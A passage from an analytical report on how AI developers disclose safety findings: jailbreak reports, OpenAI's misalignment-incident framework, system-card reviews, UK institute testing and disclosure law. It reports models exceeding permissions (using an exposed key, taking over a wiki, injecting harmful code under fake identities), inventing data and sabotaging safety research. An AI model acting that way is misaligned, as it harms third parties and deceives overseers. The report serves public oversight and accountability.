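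The change supports Katie Moussouris's view that Amazon's researchers had mostly got the model to do ordinary defensive work. It also affects how a later reader should understand the finding, because Anthropic resolved part of the problem by deciding the behaviour was acceptable. Anthropic didn't explain this, though two sentences would have been enough, so a reader has to compare the September policy with an article by the one outside expert who saw the report.

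Anthropic also writes that Fable 5.1's safeguards cause fewer false alarms than Fable 5's did at launch. But customers in August had the stricter safeguards from July, which Anthropic says flagged harmless coding requests more often than the launch version did. A comparison with the July safeguards would have shown how much the response to Amazon's report had increased false alarms and how much of that increase Anthropic had since reversed.

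### OpenAI's rules for reporting misalignment

OpenAI's agents had been writing to outside websites, including DSEwiki, a nearly abandoned German wiki for software developers. On 4 September 2026, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective described roughly 17,000 posts there. They had rebuilt the deleted pages from the wiki's edit history. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged the next day that it had not disclosed the episode and promised a framework for reporting later findings.

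In a post quoted in Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says It Wants to Create a Standard for Revealing AI Alignment*, OpenAI wrote that it needed standards for sharing incidents, "not just misalignment properties of our models". System cards mostly describe those properties. A test result might show that a model breaks a rule in 2% of trials, but users and other developers may also need to know that it recently broke one on a third party's website.

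The framework followed on 16 September, in OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, together with reports on six incidents. OpenAI defines misalignment broadly, as behaviour inconsistent with a model's intended goals, instructions or safety constraints. Gulf News' *OpenAI unveils system to track and disclose AI misalignment incidents* describes how a case moves through the company:

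1. An employee flags a possible incident to the safety and alignment teams.
2. Investigators establish what happened, what they still don't know, whether it affected anyone outside OpenAI, and whether to publish it.
3. They put the case on one of three tracks. OpenAI aims to publish straightforward cases within six business days, and cases that need a minor investigation within 12. Complex cases have no fixed timetable.

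A published report covers what happened, any harm, and how OpenAI discovered the behaviour. OpenAI may publish it before finding a fix. This would be a considerable improvement on its earlier practice, which it called ad hoc. ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* explains that OpenAI had often waited until it had several cases to report together, or had put them in the system card of a newly released model.

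The first six reports show how long OpenAI could take to publish an incident after discovering it. Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* lists the discovery dates. OpenAI found the most recent incident on 9 August, 38 days before publication, and others on 25 May, 114 days before. In one of the May incidents, a model used an exposed access key without permission to look up earnings figures, then invented the figures when it could not get them.

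Deadlines also don't help with incidents nobody has noticed. In one of the reports, a model uploaded a file to the internet so that it could cite it as a source. The Indian Express's *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* dates such an upload to October 2025. If this is the same case that OpenAI discovered on 25 May, the company took about seven months to find it and nearly four more to publish it.

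The most serious incidents may still take longest to disclose. Rai writes in *OpenAI tightens AI safety rules as Claude exposes flaws in its systems* that security, legal and responsible disclosure requirements take priority in serious cases involving third parties. Such a case could easily end up on the track without a deadline. This is reasonable because a company whose systems an agent has entered needs time to repair them before everyone knows how the agent got in. But a deadline for a short notice, with the details to follow, would leave time for repairs and still tell the public that something had happened.

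The press accounts of the framework describe how employees flag cases but do not mention a way for outsiders to do so. In a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI says that it watches for safety incidents discovered by people inside and outside the company, and that it may learn of one from user feedback, external reporting forms, regulators or the press. An outsider's report could therefore reach an employee who then flags it. But the outsider would have no published right to a decision, and the targets of six and 12 days might not apply from the date of the original report.

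It is also uncertain which outside findings would qualify. OpenAI plans to report unauthorised actions, coordination between models, attempts to evade oversight and failures of existing safety measures. A jailbreak could count as a failed safety measure, but bad advice about self-harm might not, even though OpenAI clearly did not intend the model to give it. OpenAI says it wants to develop more objective criteria with outside researchers, other developers, standards bodies and regulators.

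### What outsiders could verify about Fable 5

*CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* summarises a June 2026 review of the card by the Centre for AI Security and Safety at Simula, a Norwegian research institute. The researchers compared the card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google, but did not test the models. They assessed how transparent the documents were, whether outsiders could verify the claims, and how Anthropic had reported its results.

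Simula found that outsiders could not reproduce several of Anthropic's strongest benchmark results. Some depended on Anthropic's internal testing software or private grading methods, and others needed very large computing budgets or settings that the public API does not offer. It found similar practices at the other companies. Simula rated Anthropic above OpenAI and Google for comparing its models with competitors' and for disclosing contamination, where a model has seen test material during training. But it criticised Anthropic for no longer giving some of the details about contamination that it used to give.

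Simula's most serious criticism is that Anthropic reported safety regressions "quietly beneath a reassuring headline". It gives three examples, some more convincing than others.

The UK AI Security Institute found that Mythos 5 was about seven times as likely as an earlier model to sabotage safety research. Simula is right that a reader of Anthropic's summary would miss this, because Anthropic says there only that Mythos 5's behaviour is slightly behind Mythos Preview's overall. But Simula's own summary leaves out that Mythos 5 did this only when the institute had planted a record of earlier sabotage for it to continue.

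Another is the decline in handling self-harm. The criticism is weaker here because Anthropic says in its summary that there were "some regressions" and that it largely addressed them through the claude.ai system prompt. A reader might underestimate the problem in other companies' apps but would at least know about it.

The third disagreement is about resistance to prompt injection. Simula writes that Mythos 5 and its safeguards became less effective at blocking prompt injections, while Anthropic emphasises its best result yet on an outside benchmark by Gray Swan. Both claims could be true if they refer to different tests, but Simula's summary does not name the test it used, so readers cannot settle the disagreement from the two summaries.

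Simula also objected to the hidden limits on frontier model development. By the time its article appeared, while the models were offline, Anthropic had already replaced those limits and revised the card. The criticism was fair for the version released on 9 June, but a reader comparing the article with the current card would find a different description. Reviews of system cards, like tests of models, should give the date of the version they used.

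Testing the products directly did not easily solve these problems. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* explains that evaluators using the API had to either count a refusal as a failure or send the request to Opus 4.8, so the same model could have two defensible scores. Evaluators could not independently test Mythos 5 because Anthropic had not released it to the public.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index compares how much AI companies disclose. For each indicator, its researchers ask for specific information and award a point only if the company has published it. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, part of the December 2025 edition, covers the models o3 and o4-mini. On the first 29 indicators, which deal with training data and computing power, OpenAI earned one point, for naming its web crawler and explaining how websites can opt out.

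OpenAI had written that it used safety classifiers to help keep harmful material out of the training data. It lost points for not explaining how this worked, not letting a third party inspect the data, and not describing the data well enough for outsiders to replicate it. A researcher who suspects that a flaw comes from the training data therefore has little information with which to check.

The index rewards disclosure, and a company can disclose a figure that nobody has checked, so a high score would not prove that the company's safeguards work. The index is better for finding missing information than for judging whether published information is true.

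### Testing of Mythos 5.1 by the UK institute

Anthropic's June card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 has four subsections for the UK AI Security Institute, covering hacking ability, the strength of the safeguards, alignment and monitoring. The September card's table of contents lists no subsections for the institute.

Ticong (2026) reports in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* that Anthropic declined to let the institute test Mythos 5.1 before release. The article relies on the Financial Times, whose unnamed sources said the decision had caused concern in the British government. The Cabinet Office said only that the institute continued to work closely with Anthropic and other companies.

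Anthropic's reason is not public. Anthropic has limited Mythos 5.1 to selected US organisations, but Ticong points out that the institute was able to test Mythos 5, which was also restricted. A dispute about access, a shortage of time or a concern about US government rules would each fit what is known.

The institute's absence matters because several of its June findings were unresolved, including its unfinished work on a jailbreak of Fable 5 and the difficulty of monitoring Mythos 5. In September, Anthropic reported its own results on monitoring and had METR and several contracted companies run other tests. But readers cannot see how the new model performs on the institute's tests.

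Ticong reports a more recent finding that agents in one of the institute's cybersecurity tests took 19 unauthorised actions across 10 of 122 runs. Mythos 5 was involved in 17 of the actions. In one case, an agent tried to slip harmful code into a real open-source project and made up identities to win over a maintainer. A person rejected the code, and investigators found no real harm. The institute had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cybersecurity safeguards.

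In Anthropic's follow-up simulations, Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in about 30% of runs, compared with roughly 80% for Mythos 5. The improvement is encouraging, but 30% is still high, and Anthropic warns that the figure does not predict real behaviour. Ideally, the institute would have repeated its own test on Mythos 5.1 before release to check the improvement. It could still do so if Anthropic gives it access.

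### Why developers leave findings out

With a detailed public record, app developers can add the protections a model needs, other AI companies can look for the same flaw, and regulators can see whether a promised repair worked. The model's developer bears most of the burden of publishing the record.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite legal scholars who warned in 2024 that fear of lawsuits could deter developers from documenting risks, because "creating such a record might later help plaintiffs establish negligence". For example, if a company records in March that its chatbot encourages self-harm, and the chatbot still does so in June, the company may have to explain the delay in court.

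Developers care about liability. In April 2026, OpenAI testified in support of SB 3444, a bill to limit liability for mass harm traceable to frontier AI, then retreated after a public backlash. Anthropic had lobbied against the bill from the start. This doesn't prove that a lawyer kept any particular finding out of a system card, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave present the link between liability concerns and unanswered reports only as a possibility.

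Silence can also create legal risk, which weakens the legal argument for it. If a developer ignores a researcher's email and someone is later harmed, the researcher's copy could show that the company was warned and did nothing. A dated entry describing the report, the fix and the retest would be much easier to defend. Silence protects a company most when nobody outside knows about the flaw, which is also when the public most depends on the company to disclose it.

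Developers have a stronger reason to withhold the details of an attack, because a working jailbreak in a system card would reach far more attackers than a private report would. But that reason doesn't apply to the number of reports, the severity, the affected versions, or the success rate before and after the fix. The GPT-5 addendum gives this kind of information about failures without including any of the conversations that caused them.

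Another reason to wait is that an account published before an investigation is finished may be wrong or blame the wrong part of a system. OpenAI has partly answered this objection by agreeing to disclose some incidents before it has finished investigating or fixing them. Corrections are manageable, as Anthropic's lists of changes show.

Reputation may be the most important consideration. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that developers like to advertise how well their models withstood outside testing, so they have reason to play down a successful universal jailbreak. Comparisons between companies strengthen that incentive. Simula could criticise Anthropic for the sabotage finding because Anthropic had published it. A company that never invited the UK institute to test its model, or never published the result, would have given its critics less to criticise.

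Reviewers can reduce the penalty for disclosing flaws by treating missing information as a fault, as the Transparency Index does. Customers and journalists would need to do the same, because if they only count the flaws listed in each card, the card that lists the fewest will look safest.

### What the law requires

Laws can require every developer to publish the same things, so that no company is at a disadvantage for being more open than its rivals. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has applied since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act, which largely follows it, takes effect in January 2027. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but developers that sign it can use it to show compliance with the EU's AI Act. The table lists the main duties of the largest developers.

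| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators | The developer must state how far they took part, but need not use any | Much the same as in California | Required for the riskiest models, with exceptions, for example if the model is as safe as one already assessed |
| Updates | A new report for each new or substantially modified model | Much the same as in California | An update when the developer's reasons for accepting the risk no longer hold |
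| Serious incidents | Report to the state within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | Report to the state within 72 hours | Report to the EU's AI Office, usually within 2 to 15 days depending on the harm |
| Duty to publish an outsider's finding | None | None | None |

California lets a developer include the required report in a system card. The report must summarise the developer's assessment of catastrophic risks, a term that excludes most of the flaws people report. OpenAI's main example of such a risk, in its framework for complying with the Californian and European rules, is an incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Bad advice to a distressed user or a leak of one patient's records would be far less severe.

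The incident rules have a similar gap. Most of California's definition of a critical safety incident requires injury or a catastrophic risk that has already materialised. The definition also covers a model that deceives its developer in a way that clearly raises catastrophic risk, but not during a test designed to provoke such behaviour. A dangerous jailbreak that a researcher demonstrates and reports privately is therefore probably not a reportable incident. Members of the public can report critical incidents to the state, but the state keeps individual reports out of its public records.

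The European code has the strongest duty to keep a record current. Under it, OpenAI says it will update a model's report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its basis for accepting the model's risk has been "materially undermined". A serious incident could meet that test, and a serious enough flaw found by outside researchers probably could too. OpenAI also decides every six months whether the reports on its most capable models need updating. It can skip an update if the model's capabilities have not materially changed, if a more capable model is due within a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe to, or safer than, an earlier one.

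The first of these exceptions is poorly suited to flaws found by outside researchers. A new jailbreak can make a model more dangerous to release without changing its capabilities, so a developer that looked only at capabilities could decide it had nothing to update. The separate duty to respond when the risk assessment no longer holds should cover the worst cases, but the developer is the first to judge whether the assessment still holds.

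An updated report also goes to the AI Office, and the public is entitled to a summary at most. If Anthropic was right that the technique in Amazon's finding added no new ability, the code would probably have required nothing. If the US administration was right that the technique unlocked the model's full hacking skills, Anthropic would have had to reassess the risk and tell the AI Office, but it could still have left Amazon's name and most of the details out of anything it published.

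California prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they are made in good faith. A developer that knew of a working universal jailbreak for biological weapons and still publicly claimed that its safeguards were unbroken could be breaking this law. Researchers have some leverage under the law if they keep dated copies of their reports. The law would not help a researcher whose finding the developer never mentions.
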